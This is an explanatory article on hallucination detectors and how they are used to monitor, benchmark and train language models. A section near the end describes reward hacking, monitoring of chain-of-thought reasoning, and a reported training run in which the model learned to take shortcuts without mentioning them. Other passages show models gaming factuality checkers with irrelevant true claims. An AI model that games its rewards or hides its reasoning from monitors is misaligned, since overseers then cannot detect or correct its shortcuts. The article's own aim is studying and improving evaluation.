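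A small sample of passed answers is unlikely to reveal the fall in recall, because 400 answers would contain about five hallucinations before the upgrade and seven after it. It is better to retest the detector on newly labelled answers before every planned change to the model, prompt or documents, and to combine several weeks of samples to look for unplanned changes. Răduță and colleagues suggest trying a change on about 10% of traffic first and automatically returning to the old version if scores fall. Those scores also come from detectors, so the trial needs some human labels too.

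## Using detectors to rank models

A benchmark applies pre-release testing to many models instead of one product. Its maker gives every model the same tasks, runs a detector over their answers and publishes the share flagged for each model.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara has published a ranking of this kind since 2023, scored by its own detector, HHEM. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. Each model summarised about 1,000 articles from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia, half of them shorter than about 217 words. The leaderboard ranked models by the share of their summaries that HHEM flagged, and by 2025 it covered more than 130 models.

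The team, most of whom worked at Vectara, also tested HHEM against human labels. The open version 2.1 averaged 65.8% balanced accuracy on four sets of summaries, compared with 77.4% for GPT-4o with its best prompt. HHEM scored 52.6% on one of the four, FaithBench, which is little better than guessing. FaithBench contains ten models' summaries of 75 articles. Its makers chose these articles because detectors, including HHEM, often disagreed about them, so HHEM is probably more accurate on ordinary articles.

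Tamber and colleagues proposed FaithJudge, in which a language model judges a summary after reading other summaries of the same article, with hallucinations marked by people. Using nine labelled summaries as examples and OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge raised balanced accuracy on FaithBench to 84%. The judge caught 322 of 396 summaries with clear hallucinations (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones (13%). These figures leave out summaries whose additions people considered harmless or debatable. Counting those as hallucinations too lowered balanced accuracy to 77.6%.

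The HHEM leaderboard ordered 16 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten models differently from the human labels, while FaithJudge ordered only 6 differently. The comparison somewhat favours FaithJudge because it judged the same summaries as the people did, while the leaderboard used many other articles. FaithJudge also needs human labels for each article, so adding new documents takes a lot of work.

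In late 2025 Vectara replaced the leaderboard's documents because the leading models' scores had become too similar. The new set has more than 7,700 articles in fields such as law, medicine and finance. They run up to 32,000 tokens, and about half are complex. The prompt forbids inferences and outside knowledge and limits each summary to a fifth of the article's length. Hallucination rates rose, and scores from before and after the change are not comparable. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro exceeded 10%, with Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6%. These more capable models may make more of the inferences that the prompt forbids.

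The rate covers only the articles that a model summarises, so a model could lower it by refusing difficult ones. Vectara therefore also publishes each model's answer rate, and it limited its top-25 list to models that answered at least 95% of the time. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* lists HHEM-2.3 as the current detector and 11 May 2026 as the date of the last update.

### How a detector's errors change the order

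A published hallucination rate includes false alarms, and the detector's recall and false positive rate can differ between models. Suppose model A hallucinates in 4% of its summaries and model B in 6%. The table shows the rates that would be published under different assumptions about the detector.

| Model | True rate | Recall | False positive rate | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 80% | 10% | 12.8% |
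| B, same detector errors as for A | 6% | 80% | 10% | 14.2% |
| B, subtler hallucinations | 6% | 50% | 10% | 12.4% |
| B, fewer false alarms | 6% | 80% | 8% | 12.3% |

When the detector has the same error rates on both models, the order is correct, but the measured gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.4. B appears better than A if its hallucinations are harder to spot or its style sets off slightly fewer false alarms. A two-point difference in the false positive rate is enough to reverse the order, because most of the flags are false alarms.

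A larger test reduces sampling error but not the detector's bias towards one model. At a published rate of 13%, the margin of error from sampling is about 2 points with 1,000 articles and under 1 point with 7,700.

Some models in FaithJudge's ranking differ very little. Out of 511 responses from each model, GPT-3.5 Turbo had 76 with hallucinations (14.9%), GPT-4o had 81 (15.9%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 82 (16.1%). The margin of error on each rate is about 3 points, so these results don't show that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the three, is the most faithful. The ranking also depends on which model is the judge. With o3-mini as the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash had 52 hallucinated responses and o3-mini had 64. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash had 31 and o3-mini had 29, so each judge found fewer hallucinated responses from the other model than from itself.

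### Google's FACTS benchmarks

Google's FACTS benchmarks use language models as judges. The first, FACTS Grounding, has 1,719 tasks in which a model must write a long answer based on a document of up to 32,000 tokens. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports an early top score of 83.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from a panel of three judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) kept these tasks, changed the judges and added three tests. FACTS Search gives every model the same search engine, FACTS Parametric tests memory, and FACTS Multimodal asks about images. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the data-science platform Kaggle runs the tests and keeps some questions private.

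An answer passes FACTS Grounding only if the document supports every claim and the answer addresses the request. When a user asks why a company's revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" fails because it gives no reasons. These are some results from December 2025, in percent.

| Model | Grounding | Search | Parametric | Multimodal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
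| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 | 76.4 | 46.1 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 | 63.2 | 46.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 55.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on knowledge (Parametric) and Search, but lower on keeping to a document (Grounding), which fits its poor result on Vectara's leaderboard. For a product that answers from documents, the Grounding score is more useful than the average. According to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, the leading scores in March 2026 were 76.2% on Grounding, by GPT-5.2, and 85.6% on Search and 78.9% on Parametric, both by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

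The judges for FACTS Grounding are not very accurate. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human labels on 320 responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the labels 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%, while a program that passed every response would have agreed 79% of the time. The researchers chose these two judges because they did best on a measure that gives grounded and ungrounded responses equal weight. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught about half of the ungrounded responses and wrongly failed 17% of the grounded ones, while GPT-5 caught 68% and wrongly failed 27%. At these error rates, a true gap of 10 points between two models would shrink to about 4 in the judges' average score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 5-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro could therefore reflect a larger real difference, or it could come partly from the judges making different errors on the two models.

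### A current test of knowledge without documents

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests what models know about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly, so declining to answer does not lower the score. In late 2026, the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

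Scores have risen quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only 4 of 40 models scored above zero when the benchmark launched in 2025, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. Before the latest revision, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' list with 44 points. The revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores, so the improvement is larger than these numbers suggest.

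The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which it defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This rate differs from Vectara's because it leaves out correct answers. Judging by its scores, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to another 9%, so its hallucination rate was about 57%. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and, according to Live in the Future, a hallucination rate of 86%. That means it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly (86% of the 43% it didn't get right).

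A low rate may only show that a model rarely answers, so it is best read alongside accuracy. Earlier in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. On the current version, two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, which is also very small, is next at 8%.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

FACTS Parametric ranks models by accuracy, which puts OpenAI's o3 slightly above GPT-5, at 57.0% to 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, so o3 gave about 10 more wrong answers per 100 questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this way of scoring is a major reason models still invent facts. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

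They first explain where the errors come from. A model that generates only true statements must, in effect, be able to tell true statements from false ones, so difficulty with the second task carries over to the first. Under the paper's assumptions,

rate of generated errors ≳ 2 × rate of errors in telling true from false.

Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. For example, a model can't work out a person's birthday from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors.

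Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage it. When a benchmark scores only accuracy, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even a very unlikely guess scores better than "I don't know". When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

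They propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and stating this penalty in the question. The expected score of a guess is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The test-maker can therefore choose how sure a model should be before it answers. Here is what happens to a guess with a 60% chance of being right.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of the guess | Score for "I don't know" |
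|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

In the third row, for example, the calculation is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

In April 2026 Nature published an updated version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with new experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer it scores −56.2 and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy was a result of its caution, because when the instructions said that wrong answers carried no penalty, it answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

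The paper also reports a test of a simple way to reduce hallucinations, which is to have a model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagree. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but when wrong answers carried a penalty of 1, it raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Accuracy also fell and scores also rose for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method for all four models. Telling the models the penalty did not make them cautious enough by itself. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

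### Objections and adoption

The argument explains guessing better than other errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model can also repeat a common misconception. If the model is confident in the misconception, a penalty gives it no reason to decline. Some answers marked wrong are also correct but missing from the answer key, and a penalty of 3 or 9 makes each of these lower the model's score further.

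It is also unclear how much benchmarks contribute to hallucination. Scoring by accuracy provably rewards guessing, but GPT-5-mini declined to answer most SimpleQA questions even though the usual benchmarks give no credit for declining, so laboratories can evidently train models to be cautious anyway. There is some evidence that rewarding models for declining to answer works. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

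Choosing the penalty is difficult too. The Nature paper acknowledges that users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, and that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Sorting answers into right, wrong and declined also works better for short answers than for long ones that are partly right or include a hedge such as "I would guess".

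Few benchmarks have adopted scoring that gives models credit for admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks that the Nature paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with hallucinations. FACTS Parametric publishes accuracy on attempted questions as a secondary figure, but still ranks models by plain accuracy.

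The laboratories' own documents differ in how they report hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that GPT-5 still hallucinates, though significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons. According to the Nature paper, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests, uses a net score with a penalty of 1. The paper cites Google's launch post for Gemini 3 as an example of using SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure, which SimpleQA's makers had not intended.

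Artificial Analysis has gone further than most. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of its main index added AA-Omniscience and dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for declining to answer. The company's version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, now checks each document for hallucinations and gives no credit to a document with a material one, even if it meets every other criterion.

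## Using detectors to train models

Developers can use a detector's scores to decide which answers a model should learn to give. They can filter training examples by score, use the scores to choose the better of two answers, or use each score as a reward in reinforcement learning. These methods influence the model directly, whereas benchmarks influence it indirectly, because developers work on whatever the benchmarks measure.

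Suppose a model writes four biographies of the same person and a detector checks every claim in them. These figures are invented.

| Biography | True claims | All claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 20 | 0.80 |
| B | 12 | 20 | 0.60 |
| C | 9 | 10 | 0.90 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

Biography D has the highest score but contains far less information than Biography A. Developers who rely on the score alone may train the model to write more like D, whichever method they use.

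### Filtering training examples

To filter by score, developers have a model answer each prompt several times, keep the answer that the detector scores highest, and fine-tune the model on it. Fine-tuning minimises the loss

L = −log π(*y* | *x*),

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the kept answer *y* after the prompt *x*. The loss falls as that answer becomes more likely. From the four biographies, the model would learn to imitate D.

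*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta used VeriScore to choose training answers for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used Llama 4 to generate 7,000 factual questions modelled on real users' prompts. For 3,000 of these, they had Llama 3.1 reason and answer ten times, then kept the answer with the largest share of claims that VeriScore could support from a web search. Fine-tuning on these answers raised the supported share from 45.0% to 55.9% on six sets of test questions, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

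Filtering helped Qwen3 8B much less. When Chen, Asai and colleagues kept the best of eight answers in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the share of false claims in long answers fell only from 61.9% to 60.9%. Unlike Llama 3.1, Qwen3 could already reason before answering, so part of Meta's larger gain may come from the reasoning rather than the filter.

### Choosing the better of two answers

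Filtering throws away the worse answers, although they show what to avoid. Preference training uses both. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes a prompt *x*, a better answer *y*₁ and a worse answer *y*₂, and minimises

L = −log σ( β log [π(*y*₁ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₂ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₂ | *x*)] ).

Here π₀ is a fixed copy of the model from before this training, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the copy. At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

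DPO normally trains a model on human preferences. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used detector scores instead. For training, they sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. They scored each biography and paired every two of the same person that had different scores, which gives up to 45 pairs per person. They did the same with answers to questions about 150 medical conditions.

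The researchers tried two detectors. FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia. The other needs no documents. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a Llama model answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers in the largest matching group. The table shows the average number of claims per answer, for people and conditions outside the training set.

| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Biographies: true | Biographies: false | Medical: true | Medical: false |
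|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on sampled answers, no preferences | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Meta's chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Pairs chosen with FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Pairs chosen by the model's confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Compared with fine-tuning alone, training on the FActScore pairs raised the number of true claims and lowered the number of false ones on both tasks. The confidence pairs also removed many false claims, but they removed some true ones too. They presumably can't remove an error that a model repeats every time, since the method treats consistent answers as true. The training also changed the style. GPT-4 rated the trained Llama 1 as less conversational than before on 77.5% of 40 questions, and some biographies no longer followed the order of the person's life.

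*FLAME* (2024) built pairs from 4,950 biographies in the same way, and added pairs chosen for how well the answers followed instructions. Later work has dealt with flaws in the pairs. If a developer prefers biography A to biography B, DPO makes all of A more likely, including its four false claims. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by learning only from the sentences labelled correct in the better answer and those labelled incorrect in the worse one. In ordinary preference data, people and automatic judges sometimes prefer the less factual answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) corrects such pairs with a yes-or-no factuality label for each answer. For summaries, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) builds the pairs from several detectors, so that no single detector's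 mistakes decide them.

Length is harder to deal with, because answers often score higher by leaving out doubtful claims. The better answers therefore tend to be shorter, and a model trained with DPO can learn to be brief instead of accurate. To avoid this, Meta's team used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10% and whose shares of supported claims differed by more than 10 percentage points. If length is proportional to the number of claims, the only pair left from the four biographies is the one that prefers A to B.

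With 3,700 such pairs, DPO raised the share of supported claims from 55.9% after filtering to 67.8%, and the number of supported claims recovered to 25.7. Matching the lengths had kept the answers long but not helpful, and GPT-4o preferred them to the original model's answers only 37.8% of the time.

### Rewarding answers during training

DPO usually works from a fixed set of answers that the model wrote before training, so it can't correct mistakes that appear as the model changes. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and a detector scores them at once. The objective is to maximise the average of

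*r*(*x*, *y*) − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where *r* is the reward and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original. Developers already train models this way on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, and some companies sell simulated tasks with automatic grading for the purpose.

A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that beat the group's average more likely. The difference from the average is the answer's advantage. (Some versions also divide it by the spread of the rewards.) Meta's team used groups of four and the reward

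*r* = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*Q*,

where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the number of all claims. *Q* is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weight of detail and of general quality. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Here are the advantages of the four biographies under three rewards, leaving out *Q* and using natural logarithms.

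| Biography | Share true | *F*/(*T* + 1) | *F*/(*T* + 1) + 0.1 log(1 + *F*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 16 of 20 | −0.025 | +0.037 | +0.093 |
| B, 12 of 20 | −0.225 | −0.154 | −0.125 |
| C, 9 of 10 | +0.075 | +0.093 | +0.096 |
| D, 3 of 3 | +0.175 | +0.025 | −0.064 |

When the reward is the plain share, training makes D more likely and A less likely. Meta's team added 1 to the denominator only to avoid dividing by zero, but this also removes most of D's advantage. Adding the detail term puts D below average.

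After the filtering stage, the team trained Llama 3.1 with several versions of this reward. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
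| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second trained model has the highest share of supported claims and the lowest win rate. It had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered to explain immigration law instead, and then listed many correct facts about it. A checker that looks up claims one at a time would pass nearly all of them.

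Adding the quality term fixed most of this and lowered the supported share by only 1.6 points compared with precision alone. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues left the detail term out of their main model. That model's supported share was 68.1%, almost the same as DPO's 67.8%, so the main benefit of online training was a higher win rate. The reward probably contributed more to that gain than the training method did, because online training for precision alone reached a win rate of 43.5%, much closer to DPO's 37.8% than to the main model's 54.4%.

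Speed was another obstacle, because the original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. The team cut this to under five seconds by running VeriScore's steps in parallel. Scoring used 32 Nvidia H100 processors, and training used another 40.

### A yes-or-no reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues give an answer a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds even one. To save time, they collected up to ten web pages in advance for each training prompt. During training, a search picks the eight most relevant passages, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compares them with the whole answer in one pass. This was two to four times as fast as checking claims separately.

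The table compares rewards and methods on Qwen3 8B. AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness by having a language model compare answers to everyday requests.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Filtering | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reward from a general LLM judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
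| Reward from VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Yes-or-no reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training with the general judge made long answers less factual. In one of the paper's examples, correcting a factual error raised that judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, so a model could gain more by adding detail than by fixing the error.

With the yes-or-no reward, the number of claims in an average biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the lost claims were false. On short questions, the model learned to answer "I don't know", which earns a reward of 1 because it contradicts nothing. It declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, which covers people and things of varying fame, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When it had to answer every question, it did as well as before, so the training had not erased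 the facts it had learned.

This reward appears to favour short answers even more than VeriScore does, so it is not obvious why it works. Biographies A, B and C would all get 0 if the documents contradicted their false claims, and D would get 1. The team attributes its success to the lack of partial credit, which means a model can't raise its score with small changes of style. The KL penalty also has a large effect. With β at 0.001, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval score dropped. With β at 0.003, its answers stayed detailed. The right value seems to depend on the model, since the results in the table come from a run at 0.001 and this comparison was presumably made on the smaller Qwen3 4B.

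The team also tried changing VeriScore. Converting its score to a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5 still rewarded certain styles. Counting only contradicted claims as errors led the model to write true but less relevant statements. Asking the yes-or-no checker for a rating from 0 to 10 let the model exploit the checker's bias toward certain styles.

Other rewards combine more signals. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training, and adds rewards for general quality and correct format and a penalty for excessive length. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) scores the reasoning as well as the answer:

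*r* = answer score + average factuality score of the reasoning steps.

When a detector scores each reasoning step, a model that gets four steps right and the last one wrong still earns credit for the four. This gives the model more guidance than a single right-or-wrong mark. The detector's scores also shape the reasoning itself, which has its own risks in safety training.

### Probes as rewards

Checking every claim with a search is expensive. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses probes instead. The team used the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled the claims in Gemma's answers, and the team trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations.

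First, one probe finds the words that make a factual claim, and a second estimates whether the claim is invented. If the second probe flags the claim, Gemma must choose in a separate conversation whether to keep, withdraw or correct it, and write a note to match. A third probe for withdrawals, or a fourth for corrections, then estimates whether the note has dealt with the error. The reward is this estimate multiplied by the original Gemma model's grades for legibility and substance, so a true note gets a low reward if it is unreadable or off topic.

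The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processes the note. If they read the activations of the model being trained, that model might learn to raise its score by changing its activations without changing its text. With a frozen copy, only the text can raise the score, though it can still do so by exploiting a probe's mistakes. Scoring each note with the probes costs about a ninetieth as much as using Gemini for the same check.

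The main result is 58% fewer hallucinations, with no loss on standard benchmarks. The 58% figure requires the probes to keep running after training and pick the best of 32 notes for each flagged claim. Of the 58 points, 10 come from the trained model making fewer mistakes in the first place and 13 from notes that resolve a flagged claim. The other 35 come from inserting the notes into the answer as Gemma writes it, which makes the text that follows more accurate. Without that insertion the reduction is 31%, about the same as the untrained Gemma achieves with the probes and inserted notes. Using the trained model without the probes would therefore give only a small part of the benefit.

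### Written rules as a safety reward

Safety training needs a reward that reflects a policy. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) starts from the instructions that human labellers would have received. In a simple version of those instructions, when a model should refuse a request, a brief apology and a statement that it can't help score 7. The response loses a point for each fault, such as judgemental language, and any response with forbidden content scores 1.

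The method breaks such instructions into short statements that are either true or false of an answer. A language model estimates whether each one holds, and the reward is

*r* = *H* + *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + …,

where *H* is the score from a separate model trained only on helpfulness, φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the estimates, and the weights *w* are fitted so that the totals reproduce the ranking in the rules. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb and the fitted weights are +2 for declining, −1 for judgemental language and −4 for forbidden content. All the numbers here are invented.

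| Answer | Helpfulness | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives instructions | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Declines and scolds the user | 0.5 | 2 − 1 | 1.5 |
| Declines briefly and politely | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Rewarding helpfulness alone would teach the model to give the instructions. With the rules added, the polite refusal ranks first. Developers can also reduce over-refusal by having the rules penalise refusals of harmless requests. When the policy changes, they must write new rules and refit the weights, but they do not need a new round of human labelling. The reward still covers only the faults described in the rules.

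### When training acts on the reasoning

A detector can check whether a refusal follows the rules by reading the answer, but an agent's misconduct may be much harder to find that way. For example, a coding agent can make a test pass by special-casing the expected result instead of fixing the program. Developers call this reward hacking, and the agent's written reasoning often reveals it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o could monitor the stronger model o3-mini by reading its reasoning, and that this can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

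Developers can add the monitor to the reward, so that a model loses points for planning to cheat. *CoT Monitoring* reports that this can make agents more capable and better behaved if training optimizes only lightly against the monitor. With stronger optimization, a model can also avoid the penalty by cheating without writing down its plans.

Google examined this effect in an existing training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

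If the 26% applies to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from about 89 to 80. That is a fall of about 10%, compared with 61% for the telltale vocabulary, so the model probably also used fewer of those words when it did discuss a shortcut. A monitor that searched for those words would have reported a large improvement.

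In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although it comes from only two runs.

### Testing a model with the detector that trained it

Training a model against a detector can make the detector a less reliable test, even if the model never learns to evade it. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the detector catches 80. Training removes 60 of those 80 and none of the 20 that the detector misses. The detector now flags 20 errors, 75% fewer than before, while the model makes 40, which is 60% fewer. The detector's recall has dropped from 80% to 50%. Rajput and colleagues produced an extreme case of this problem by repeatedly retraining a Qwen model against one checker.

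Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to measure the results, so they made a rare comparison with human judgement by hiring people to check answers from Llama 1 against Wikipedia.

| Share of false claims | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 33.1% | 7.9% | 76% |
| Biographies, people | 41.8% | 15.4% | 63% |
| Medical answers, FActScore | 46.6% | 19.4% | 58% |
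| Medical answers, people | 33.8% | 16.2% | 52% |

The improvement was real, but FActScore overstated it on both tasks. In biographies written after training, FActScore found only about half as many errors as people did. The people counted the claims themselves, so some of the difference may come from how they divided the text.

The later experiments rely on automatic checks. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained with their fast version of VeriScore and tested with the original, which uses different language models to extract and check claims. They also used GPT-4o, rather than the Llama model that had supplied the reward, to judge helpfulness in the test. They call this partial evidence against overfitting and acknowledge that they left out human checks because of the cost. Both versions of VeriScore follow the same procedure, so an error in it, such as accepting irrelevant facts, would affect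 both.

The test in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* is somewhat more independent of the detector used for training. That detector, a Qwen model, looked for contradictions in whole answers. For the test, two GPT-4.1 models split each answer into claims and checked whether the evidence supported them. A model that had only learned to write statements too vague to contradict would gain less on such a test.

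Developers can make a test less reliable without training on it, by repeatedly using it to choose between versions of a model. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training when the model's score on any of ten general benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, fell by more than 10%, and then used the same ten benchmarks to show that the model had kept its abilities. Public leaderboards have a similar weakness. Vectara offers an open version of HHEM, so a laboratory could train a model against a detector closely related to the one that ranks it. The published hallucination rate would not show whether the summaries had improved or the model had adapted to HHEM.

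It makes sense to keep at least one detector of a different type out of training, and to have people label a few hundred of the model's answers afterward.

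## Who sells detection tools and what became of the companies

Several of the detectors described so far were commercial products. Vectara still sells HHEM, but Patronus AI has retired Lynx and now builds simulated tasks for training AI agents. Cleanlab, which made TLM, belongs to a company that supplies AI laboratories with training data. Since the start of 2025, larger firms have bought many of these three companies' competitors, usually to add detection tools to a much broader product.

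### What the sellers charge for

Specialist start-ups sell judgments on whether an AI system's answer is hallucinated or unsafe. The customer sends the answer, often with its source, and pays per check or through a yearly contract. Some of these start-ups are very small. AIMon raised $2.3 million in December 2024 to sell a model that detects hallucinations (SiliconANGLE, *AIMon raises $2.3M to combat AI hallucinations*, 2024).

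Other companies give their main software away and charge for a service built around it. LangChain is the largest of these. Its free library connects language models to data and tools, and its paid product, LangSmith, records what agents built with the library do. MoveTheNeedle.news' *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* (2026) gives the example of a retailer whose agent handles a disputed delivery by looking up the order, the carrier's tracking data and the refund policy. With LangSmith, the retailer can see which tools the agent called and turn the case into a test for the next version. In 2025 LangSmith's plan for teams cost $39 per person per month, plus a charge for traces (recorded runs) beyond a monthly allowance.

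Cloud providers and model developers offer detection tools alongside the models they sell. They charge by the amount of text checked, though some tools, such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint, are free to developers.

Security firms mostly sell protection against attackers. Their filters detect leaks of confidential data and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Many of these filters can also block harmful answers. Large companies usually buy them as part of a wider security contract, so prices are rarely public.

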